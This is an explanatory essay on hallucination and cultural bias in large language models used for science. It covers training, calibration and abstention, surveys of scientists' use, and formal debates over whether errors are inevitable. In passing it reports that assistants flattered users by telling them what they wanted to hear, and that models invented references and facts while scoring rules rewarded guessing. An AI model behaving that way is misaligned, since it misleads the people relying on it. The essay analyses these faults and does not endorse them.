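# Hallucination and cultural bias in large language models as obstacles to scientific use

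## What hallucination and cultural bias are, and how scientists use language models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Scientists use them to search literature, draft papers, write code, analyse data and sometimes to stand in for survey respondents. Two faults hinder this work. Models state falsehoods in the same confident tone as truths, which researchers call hallucination. Their answers also favour some cultures and languages over others, which is called cultural bias.

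Almost everyone agrees that language models hallucinate and show cultural bias, but they disagree about what causes these faults and whether anyone can remove them. Understanding the debate requires some knowledge of how developers make a model.

### How a model is made

Developers start with a very large body of text, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary that often has a hundred thousand entries or more. A common word like "table" is usually one token, while a rare word, such as the name of a village in Laos, is split into several.

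The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the function on many passages of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This quantity is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

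Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of a research paper by people at the company and at Georgia Tech, contrasts spelling and brackets with a pet's birthday. Large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, because spelling and brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the text. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text mentioned it too rarely to affect the parameters, the model has no basis for predicting it. The model still assigns probabilities to whatever comes after "was born on", and the most likely continuations all look like dates.

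After pretraining alone, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, adjust its parameters toward answers that human raters prefer, and give automatic rewards where a program can check the result, such as a sum or code that must pass tests. Human ratings also distort the training, because people like to hear that they are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that five assistants systematically told users what they wanted to hear. Raters also come from particular places and follow particular instructions, so post-training is one possible source of cultural bias.

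The finished model can answer from memory, using what pretraining and post-training stored in its parameters. It can also use retrieval, in which other software fetches documents from the web or a library of papers and adds their text to the question so that the model answers from them. Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

### Hallucination and the errors next to it

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and when asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates. Every answer had the right form. The variation in the titles suggests that the model had not learned a single wrong title from the web, because it would probably have repeated that title each time.

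Other errors look the same but have different causes. A model may give a person's years of birth and death correctly but get the age at death wrong, which is a reasoning mistake. It may repeat the false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains because it learned the claim from its training text, as pretraining is designed to make it do. Researchers call such errors imitative falsehoods, and the TruthfulQA test probes for them. A model may also misreport a document that a user asks it to summarise. Specialists call this a failure of faithfulness and distinguish it from factual error, because a summary can faithfully repeat a paper's false claims or be unfaithful by adding a correct fact that the paper never mentions.

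These distinctions matter because the errors have different remedies. Cleaner training text would help prevent models from repeating the myth about the brain, but not from getting Kalai's birthday wrong. The distinctions also matter when reading statistics, because published "hallucination rates" often combine several of these errors. Müller and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly enough to include incoherent and misleading text, and they cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases by Maleki and colleagues that found no consistent usage.

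Some researchers dislike the term "hallucination" because it comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something without an external stimulus, and language models don't perceive anything. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models are indifferent to truth, which is different from misperceiving. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for unintentionally filling gaps in memory with invented details. That arguably describes the mechanism better, but "hallucination" remains the usual term.

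### Abstention and calibration

A model does not have to answer. Abstention means declining to, for example with "I don't know", and how often a model abstains can matter more than how much it gets right. OpenAI gives results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

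On right answers alone the older model, o4-mini, comes out slightly ahead. It is also wrong on three questions in four.

A model needs a usable measure of its own reliability to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Weather forecasting is the standard example. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance. If it rains on only 40% of the days given a 70% chance, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration differs from skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

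Researchers can test a language model the same way, by collecting all the answers it gave with 70% confidence and checking whether about 70% are right. A calibrated model will still often be wrong, but researchers can use its confidence to decide when it should decline to answer. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 90%, no more than about a tenth of the answers it gives should be wrong.

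Müller and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They add that this calibration is in the model's internal probabilities, which users do not automatically see. A chatbot's reply therefore often gives an answer without its probability.

### Three kinds of cultural bias

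A language model is culturally biased when its values, knowledge or quality of answers systematically favor some cultures or language communities. It is useful to distinguish these three kinds of bias because a model can have one without the others.

Bias in values appears in answers to questions of opinion, such as whether grown children owe their parents obedience or whether divorce is ever justified. Populations around the world differ widely on these questions, and a biased model's answers are consistently closer to those of some populations than others. Bias in knowledge concerns facts about places and customs. For example, a model might describe an American Thanksgiving dinner in detail but get a Sundanese wedding wrong. Bias in quality means that how well a model answers depends on the language or dialect of the question. It might solve a physics problem correctly in English but give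 a muddled solution to the same problem in Yoruba.

No answer to a question about values, such as one about divorce, is correct for all of humanity, so researchers can't mark a model's answers right or wrong as they can, at least in principle, for knowledge and quality. They can only ask whose answers the model's resemble, and whether those are the people they are studying.

Bias in knowledge also leads to hallucination. Where the training text contains little about a place, a model that does not abstain will fill in something plausible. Partial knowledge makes it harder to decide when to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

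The acronym WEIRD, which is common in discussions of values, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced it in 2010 to criticise their own field, psychology, for drawing conclusions about people in general from samples of WEIRD people. These samples were very often university students, and WEIRD people are unusual on many measures. Researchers on language models adopted the term because models tend to resemble the same populations. Language models might have helped psychologists widen their samples, but for this reason they could reproduce the same narrowness.

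### What scientists do with the models, and which fault threatens what

Finding literature is among the most common scientific uses of language models and the one most open to hallucination. References follow a regular format that a model imitates well, but the details of a particular reference can't be worked out from that format. A model working from memory can therefore produce a likely author, a real journal and a believable year for an article that nobody wrote. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026), a review of 151 papers on language models in research, lists such non-existent studies among the main threats to academic rigour.

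When scientists use models to summarise or extract information, the problem is instead faithfulness to the source. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane, told Nature about using a model to extract data from PDF articles. The model made the research feasible, because the job would have been hard to do by hand, but it made mistakes and did not improve the quality of the work. When scientists use models to write, both kinds of error can be published under their names.

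Code and data analysis have a partial safeguard against model errors, because a program usually crashes when it calls an invented function. Running the code does not expose a badly chosen statistical test, which still returns a number.

Labelling data means sorting many items into categories, for instance marking social-media posts as hostile or harmless. Cultural bias is a bigger worry than hallucination in this task. Whether a joke is an insult depends on who hears it, and a model that applies American norms will mislabel Nigerian posts in a consistent direction. Random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but consistent errors do not, so a large dataset only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

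Studies that simulate survey respondents are even more exposed to these problems. Some social scientists ask a model to answer a questionnaire as members of the public would, often by country prompting, which means telling it to reply as a person from a named country. The model's replies are the data, so there is no document to check them against. Researchers could check them by surveying real people, but the simulation was meant to avoid that expense.

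Hallucination and cultural bias are smaller obstacles in proving theorems. Cultural values hardly affect the work, and invented steps can be caught. A model can invent a lemma as easily as a reference, but mathematicians can have it write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that fails. A human still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

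### How many scientists use them

Recent surveys all find that a majority of scientists use AI, though they differ in their respondents and questions. *Elsevier reports*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, covers a survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier. It found that 58% used AI tools, up from little more than a third a year before. Nature polled 1,907 scientists for an article of June 2026 and found that 25% used AI in their research every day, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did. In *AI in Science*, a study from Google and its partners, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used AI daily. That figure includes the use of specialised systems, such as protein-structure predictors, as well as chatbots.

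Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026. Over 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

None of these surveys used a random sample of the world's scientists. Nature's respondents chose to take part, and Google and Anthropic sell the tools they are asking about. Well over half of researchers probably use these tools at least occasionally, but the share who use them daily could be a quarter or a half.

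Company logs are a better record of what scientists use language models for. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, so scientists use the model most for the tasks where hallucination does the most harm. Use of Claude looks different, with data analysis making up 34% of research sessions with Claude and 48% of those with Anthropic's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

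Checking takes up part of the time saved. The scientists in the Google study reported saving nearly seven hours a week but spending substantial time verifying output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists came back with a request for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may also have checked answers to the other two thirds, since a scientist can compare an answer with the original paper without telling the chatbot. According to 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, in the newspaper China Science Daily, OpenAI also questioned 251 of the scientists in that study, and about 45% said that the time spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. These scientists were already keen on AI. In Nature's broader and more sceptical group, 63% thought the risks of using such tools to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, but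 nearly 60% felt they would fall behind without the tools.

Whether scientists will always have to check so much depends on whether these faults are inherent in learning from human language or developers can reduce them, and researchers disagree about this. Some think the faults are inherent, because many facts appear in text too rarely for a model to learn them and text covers some peoples far more fully than others. Others blame choices in training and scoring, such as tests that score a lucky guess above "I don't know", and expect the faults to shrink when developers choose differently. A third group expects errors to remain whatever developers do, and works on catching them before they do damage, using retrieval, automatic checks and human review.

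## The view that both problems come with learning from text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. The model can therefore learn false claims that many people repeated, while learning little about customs that few people wrote about. For this reason, some researchers think hallucination and cultural bias are inherent. They argue that better tests and more careful raters may change how often these faults appear, but that the cause is the text the model learns from.

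### Plausible text and true text

In *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out to scientists that training text mixes facts with jokes, fiction, opinions and mistakes. A model is more likely to produce a string of words the more often it appears in that text, so its answers follow a rough consensus of what people have put online. Human raters can't fix this because they can judge facts only within their own knowledge, so they mark down obvious falsehoods and miss subtle ones. The assistant then becomes reliable on matters users can easily check, which teaches them to trust it on matters they can't. The researchers therefore worry less about wild inventions than about small, confidently stated inaccuracies, which even experts can miss.

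They propose that scientists use a model only for what they call zero-shot translation, which means changing the form of information the scientists already have. The scientist supplies the facts, and the model turns bullet points into prose, data into plotting code, or one laboratory machine's output into another's input. To illustrate, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It wrongly answered that organisations need a person's explicit consent to process personal data, when consent is only one of several legal grounds. When they gave it a list of vetted facts adapted from the British regulator's guidance, it got this point right.

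Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the proposal with one prompt to a model from 2023, which doesn't test it. They also admit that errors still occur, for instance when a model writes code for an obscure library and invents functions that the library doesn't have. The rule is also restrictive, because a scientist who follows it can't ask a model which papers exist on a subject. Retrieval loosens the rule by letting software pick the documents, but then nobody has vetted them.

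Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West go further in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, a four-sided exchange in PNAS edited into one article by Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025). They argue that a language model is a model of which word forms occur together, and contains none of the information a reader would get from those words. In a literature review, they say, a human reads a paper and derives a claim from it, whereas a model produces the claim and then predicts which citations usually accompany text of that kind. Even when the citation is real and fits the claim, the claim didn't come from it. They think training on better text doesn't help, and give the example of Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific papers in 2022 and withdrew after three days because it fabricated papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors.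 They would prefer that developers build small tools for one task and test them on it.

The argument about citations is strong for models that answer from memory but weaker for models that use retrieval, which receive the paper's text before they write anything.

Eric Schulz and five co-authors object, in the same exchange, that "models of word form distributions" describes a model fresh from pretraining, whose output is poor. They write that a post-trained model can combine concepts and criticise its own output, so scientists should treat it like a research assistant who does good work and needs checking. Bender and her co-authors reply that people can take responsibility for mistakes and learn from them, while tools just produce errors. This is a good answer about accountability, but it doesn't address how rare post-training can make the errors, which a scientist would want to know when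 deciding whether to use the tool.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" and apply Frankfurt's definition to chatbots instead. They argue that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so nothing has gone wrong inside it when a sentence turns out false.

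This seems right about the process, but a process can be reliable without caring about the truth. A thermometer tracks the temperature without caring about it. If training rewards correct answers, a model's output could follow the truth closely even if nothing in the model values truth. The claim that indifference makes error inevitable needs a further premise, that the process cannot track the truth where it matters.

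Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) supply that premise in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal of OpenAI's claim that scoring rules encourage models to guess. They call the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, a "coherence engine". During training, the network places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words occur together. Where people have written a lot, extending such patterns tends to produce true sentences. Where they have written little, the signal is weak, and nothing in the network distinguishes a missing fact from any other weak pattern. The network still has to output something, so it fills the gap with whatever fits. On this account, "I do not know" is another phrase the network learned from the contexts in which people wrote it, and doesn't reflect an internal state of ignorance. Rewarding the phrase would then teach the model when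 people usually say it, not when the model is about to be wrong.

Their evidence is an experiment with a "Licensing Oracle", a program outside the model that checks each proposed answer against a database and blocks any answer it can't confirm. No false answers got through on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. But the program would block false answers from any source, even one that picked names at random. The experiment therefore shows that a checker works on questions its database covers, but not that a model is unable to learn to abstain by itself.

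OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA suggest that models can distinguish, at least roughly, the questions they would get wrong. If o4-mini had abstained on half the questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini did abstain on about half, yet its share was only two points below o4-mini's. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but the abstentions seem to have been mostly on questions that the model would have got wrong.

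### Every text has an author somewhere

Deleting every false sentence from the training text would reduce the worry about falsehood but not the worry about culture, because particular people wrote the remaining sentences, in particular languages, about things they found worth writing down. The consensus that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe is a consensus of texts, so a small community that publishes a great deal outweighs a large one that publishes little.

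To balance the training text, developers would first have to decide what balance means. If every person counts equally, India and China dominate. If every language counts equally, Icelandic weighs as much as Hindi, and if every country does, Luxembourg weighs as much as Nigeria. Each rule is defensible, but choosing one is a value judgement, so no corpus is neutral. More text on whether grown children should obey their parents only changes whose answer a model gives. Hallucination is different, because more text about a person helps a model give the right birthday.

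Two other groups in the PNAS exchange apply the argument to science. Marco Marelli and five co-authors write that current models mostly reflect WEIRD populations and that users can't easily prompt them to represent others. They fear that this will distort citations and further marginalize scientists who are already marginal. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman write that the choice of research problems depends on cultural and historical sensibilities. For example, scientists no longer approach homosexuality as a disorder, and Western climatologists now pay attention to regions they used to neglect. Botvinick and Gershman argue that such changes come from a human point of view that machines can't take over. A model trained on the psychiatry of 1950 would have suggested research questions that fit the assumptions of that period.

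The claim that no text is neutral is hard to deny, but it implies much less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It applies equally to encyclopaedias, libraries and human researchers. The size and direction of a model's bias depend on who happened to write the most, so they can't be inferred from the claim alone. A lopsided corpus also doesn't prevent accurate description. A historian who grew up in Lyon can describe Javanese inheritance customs well after reading enough about them. A scientist who simulates Javanese survey respondents needs that kind of accuracy, and would have to measure whether a model has it.

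### Errors that multiply with length

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, made a different argument, about how models generate text, in the slides of a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, the probability that all n tokens stay inside is (1−e)^n. With e = 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens is wholly correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

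The algebra is correct. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists the argument's assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and a text never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun agreed in an interview that independence is a strong assumption.

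Errors in real text tend to come in groups. A model that confuses two chemists with the same surname will also get the birthplace, university and prizes wrong. If texts of 1,000 tokens contain an average of one error each and the errors are independent, 37% of the texts contain none. If the same number of errors come in groups of ten, about 90% of the texts contain none.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer another reason for a gentler decline. They cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and suggest that the serious risk lies in these tokens. If that share stays constant, a text twice as long has twice as many risky tokens, so the decline is slower but still exponential. Their argument therefore also depends on the number of risky tokens growing more slowly than the text. They put this forward as a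 hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the writer Gwern argued that a model that reasons in writing can start with a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer, so the probability of error rises and then falls. Miranda proposes a formula in which a text is either on track or off track and can return after leaving. If it leaves the track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.01, it is on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. Miranda suggests fitting this curve and LeCun's to real data, but reports no results.

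In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how models fail over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to every word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Since the model had all the knowledge and the whole plan, it could fail only by making mistakes in carrying out the plan. Most models that answered without reasoning first were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15.

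Their error rate per step also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, and the more they planted, the more mistakes the models made later. Larger models showed the effect too. This is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the formula holds e constant. But models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by their earlier mistakes. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while the reasoning model R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

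Reasoning models don't reliably correct themselves, though. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 study of four models, examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems and classed 89% as cases where the model built on an early mistake instead of repairing it. The 89% figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the models recovered from early mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a 40% drop in accuracy when the first step of the reasoning is wrong. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), concludes that models can't be relied on to improve their reasoning by rereading it without outside feedback. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest of three models only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct.

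Theory doesn't settle the matter in LeCun's favour either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that next-token training can avoid amplifying errors entirely if the type of model can represent the process that produced the data. If it can't, amplification is still avoidable in principle, but there is a limit to what efficient algorithms can achieve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline with length in more general terms, but it relies on the same doubtful assumption that later tokens never undo an error.

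So (1−e)^n is a poor description of current models. LeCun's slides also listed mathematics and tool use among such models' weaknesses, but models now do both well, including long machine-checked proofs. A narrower worry remains about prose. A wrong date in the second paragraph of a literature review doesn't produce an error message the way a failed proof step does, so the model may build the next five paragraphs on it.

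### What the impossibility proofs prove

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, try to settle the question mathematically. They treat a trained model as a computable function, meaning that some program can compute its answer to every question in finite time. They assume a ground truth, a function that gives the one correct answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with the ground truth on at least one question.

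The proof starts from any collection of models that a program could list one after another. All models that run in polynomial time form such a collection, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Every existing language model belongs to it. Each model enters the list once for every stage of its training, so that further training offers no escape. Questions are finite strings of characters, so a program can list them too. Now write down every model's answer to every question. With yes-or-no answers the corner of the table might look like this:

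| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so the correct answer to question 0 is the opposite of model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. A program can compute the correct answers by running model i on question i and returning a different answer.

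Xu and colleagues then strengthen the construction so that each model gives more than one wrong answer. They let the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to i, which is possible when answers can be any string. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later one. They next take any single computable model, list only its own training stages, and repeat the argument. For every computable model, there is therefore some ground truth on which it errs infinitely often, so no model can eliminate all of its hallucinations by checking its own output.

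Xu and colleagues' proof is mathematically sound, but it constructs the truth from the models' own answers so that each model fails. Ordinary facts, such as a person's birthday, aren't defined that way. They also offer more natural examples, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings, so no model could list them all, but this has little to do with why a chatbot invented a dissertation title. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, and that their general theorem doesn't apply when a model receives outside knowledge about the truth in question.

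Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that there is a single ground truth on which every computable model makes errors. They argue that this hardly matters, because errors on infinitely many questions can still be very rare. For example, if half of the questions people ask were one word long, a quarter two words, an eighth three, and so on, the infinitely many possible questions longer than twenty words would together make up about one in a million of those asked. A model could fail on all of these longer questions and almost no user would notice.

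Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the ground truth and however often people ask each question, enough correct training data can push the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has met and returns an empty string for anything else. For questions of up to 50 characters drawn from a 27-character alphabet, their bound on the training data exceeds 10^73 examples, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. They don't recommend this method, but use it to show that when models hallucinate in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than the limit described by the diagonal argument.

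This reply gives some support to the view that learning from text is to blame. It assumes that the training data cover nearly everything people ask, and that the answers in the data are correct, or at least that the most frequent answer to each question is. Real text meets neither assumption well. Kalai and Vempala's statistical lower bound on hallucination in pretrained models, which depends on how rarely some facts appear, is a better guide to this weakness than any diagonal argument.

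Neither proof makes much allowance for the answer "I don't know". In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers systems that may answer yes, no or "abstain". A system that always abstains never hallucinates, so the question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. If a program that always halts answered yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, then whatever it answered for the rest, its yes answers would form a set containing all the provable statements and none of the refutable ones. Logicians proved decades ago that no program can compute such a set, so this program can't exist. Any system that never errs on these statements must therefore abstain on some that the theory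 proves or refutes.

Under Imamura's result, a model can avoid error, but in some subjects it can do so only by leaving some questions unanswered. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, because an algorithm can decide whether any statement in it is true. Imamura adds that the theorem is not an estimate of how often actual models hallucinate.

All three papers prove results about computable systems in general, which include chess programs, weather models and the Licensing Oracle. Imamura states that the system may be neural, symbolic, rule-based or a hybrid. Because none of the proofs refers to text or its sources, they can't support the claim that learning from text is what makes models hallucinate, although people often cite them for it. LeCun's formula has the same limitation, since it would apply equally to a program that writes music one note at a time.

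### What would count against this view

Ackermann and Emanuilov's position is the most open to refutation. Their central premise is false if researchers can tell from a model's internal activity which answers are likely to be wrong, and if training can use that signal to teach the model to abstain from those answers. A fair test would hold the model fixed, vary only the reward for abstaining, and compare the result with random abstention.

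The broader claim about hallucination can be tested in a similar way. If two assistants are built from the same pretrained model and one states several times as many falsehoods as the other, most of the difference must come from what developers did after pretraining. If confident falsehoods stay about as common after developers have spent years rewarding models for saying "I don't know", that supports the view. If programs that predict proteins or generate images also produce confident errors, the problem comes from learning from patchy data of any kind.

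To test this view on cultural bias, researchers would again start from one pretrained model and post-train it with Kenyan raters. If its answers moved from American opinion to Kenyan opinion, as measured by surveys the model had not seen, the training text would be a starting point that developers can move away from. It would still be true that no corpus is neutral, since no measurement can refute that claim, but scientists would have about as little reason to worry about it as they do about libraries, which are not neutral either.

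## The view that training and scoring cause them and can be changed

OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answer about the same share of SimpleQA questions correctly, but o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Because of gaps like this, some researchers think hallucination in finished assistants depends mostly on developers' choices. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, make the fullest case for this view in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They accept that pretraining makes a model err, but argue that later training could remove these errors and doesn't because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. OpenAI released a preprint in September 2025, and Nature published the article in April 2026.

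### Where the errors come from

Some errors concern facts that follow no pattern and appear in the training text once or never, such as the birthday of someone whose only public record is an obituary.

A model can also represent a pattern badly. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out and then counts correctly. An older kind of program, the trigram model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It must be wrong at least half the time over this sentence and the same one about a man.

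Invented references may also belong here. Authors, publishers and libraries mention most publications many times, so few publications should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they don't test this explanation.

Besides myths like the one about the brain, training text contains statements that have gone out of date, such as the name of a country's health minister. A model can also answer wrongly when a question is unlike anything in its training text, and some tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, are beyond any practical computer.

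Post-training may add another cause, because people who rate answers may prefer a confident one to "I don't know". That would fit the finding by Sharma and colleagues that assistants tell users what they want to hear. Kalai and colleagues have no data on human raters, but they found a similar preference in the instructions for WildBench, a test in which language models grade replies to real users' requests. A reply that doesn't help the user meaningfully gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a made-up answer.

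### Why true text still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make some errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones, with |E| and |V| standing for their sizes. The rule is to judge a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. The researchers then imagine testing this rule on a mixture, half of it true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half of it errors picked at random. They prove that

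error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes something false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the mixture that the rule gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with the share of real text that those statements make up.

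Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday, and ignore abstention for now. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as false. This is incorrect only for the true date, which makes up half of the mixture, so the misjudgement rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The error rate must therefore be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

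The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold adds at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate but only half as much to the misjudgement rate. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as real text does. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the false ones get the rest.

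The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always answers "I don't know". If the training text states birthdays and the model never does, δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to about zero. But pretraining discourages this. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 50% of the text, but a model gives them a total probability of 30%. Scaling their probabilities up would then lower the average of −log p, which pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of that average under such scaling, so it should be near zero once training has settled.

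### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the researchers derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found exactly once. With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The third term accounts for random variation in which facts the training text contains, and it shrinks as N grows. The last term is again the miscalibration.

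Suppose there are a billion training examples about birthdays, and a fifth of them state a birthday found nowhere else. Then sr is 0.20, min|E| is 364 and N is 10^9. The second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0050, which leaves an error rate of at least 0.19 before subtracting δ. With a million examples, the third term would be 0.12 and the bound about 0.08. With ten thousand, the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate of no more than about 20% in the billion-example case, so the bound can't be much improved.

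The singleton rate helps predict errors because it estimates how often facts missing from the training text will come up, which nobody can count directly. The model could memorise the facts it has seen once, but it has no chance to memorise the missing ones. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a naturalist's records belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is roughly one in five. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be missing from it, and a calibrated model will supply dates for them as often as real text does.

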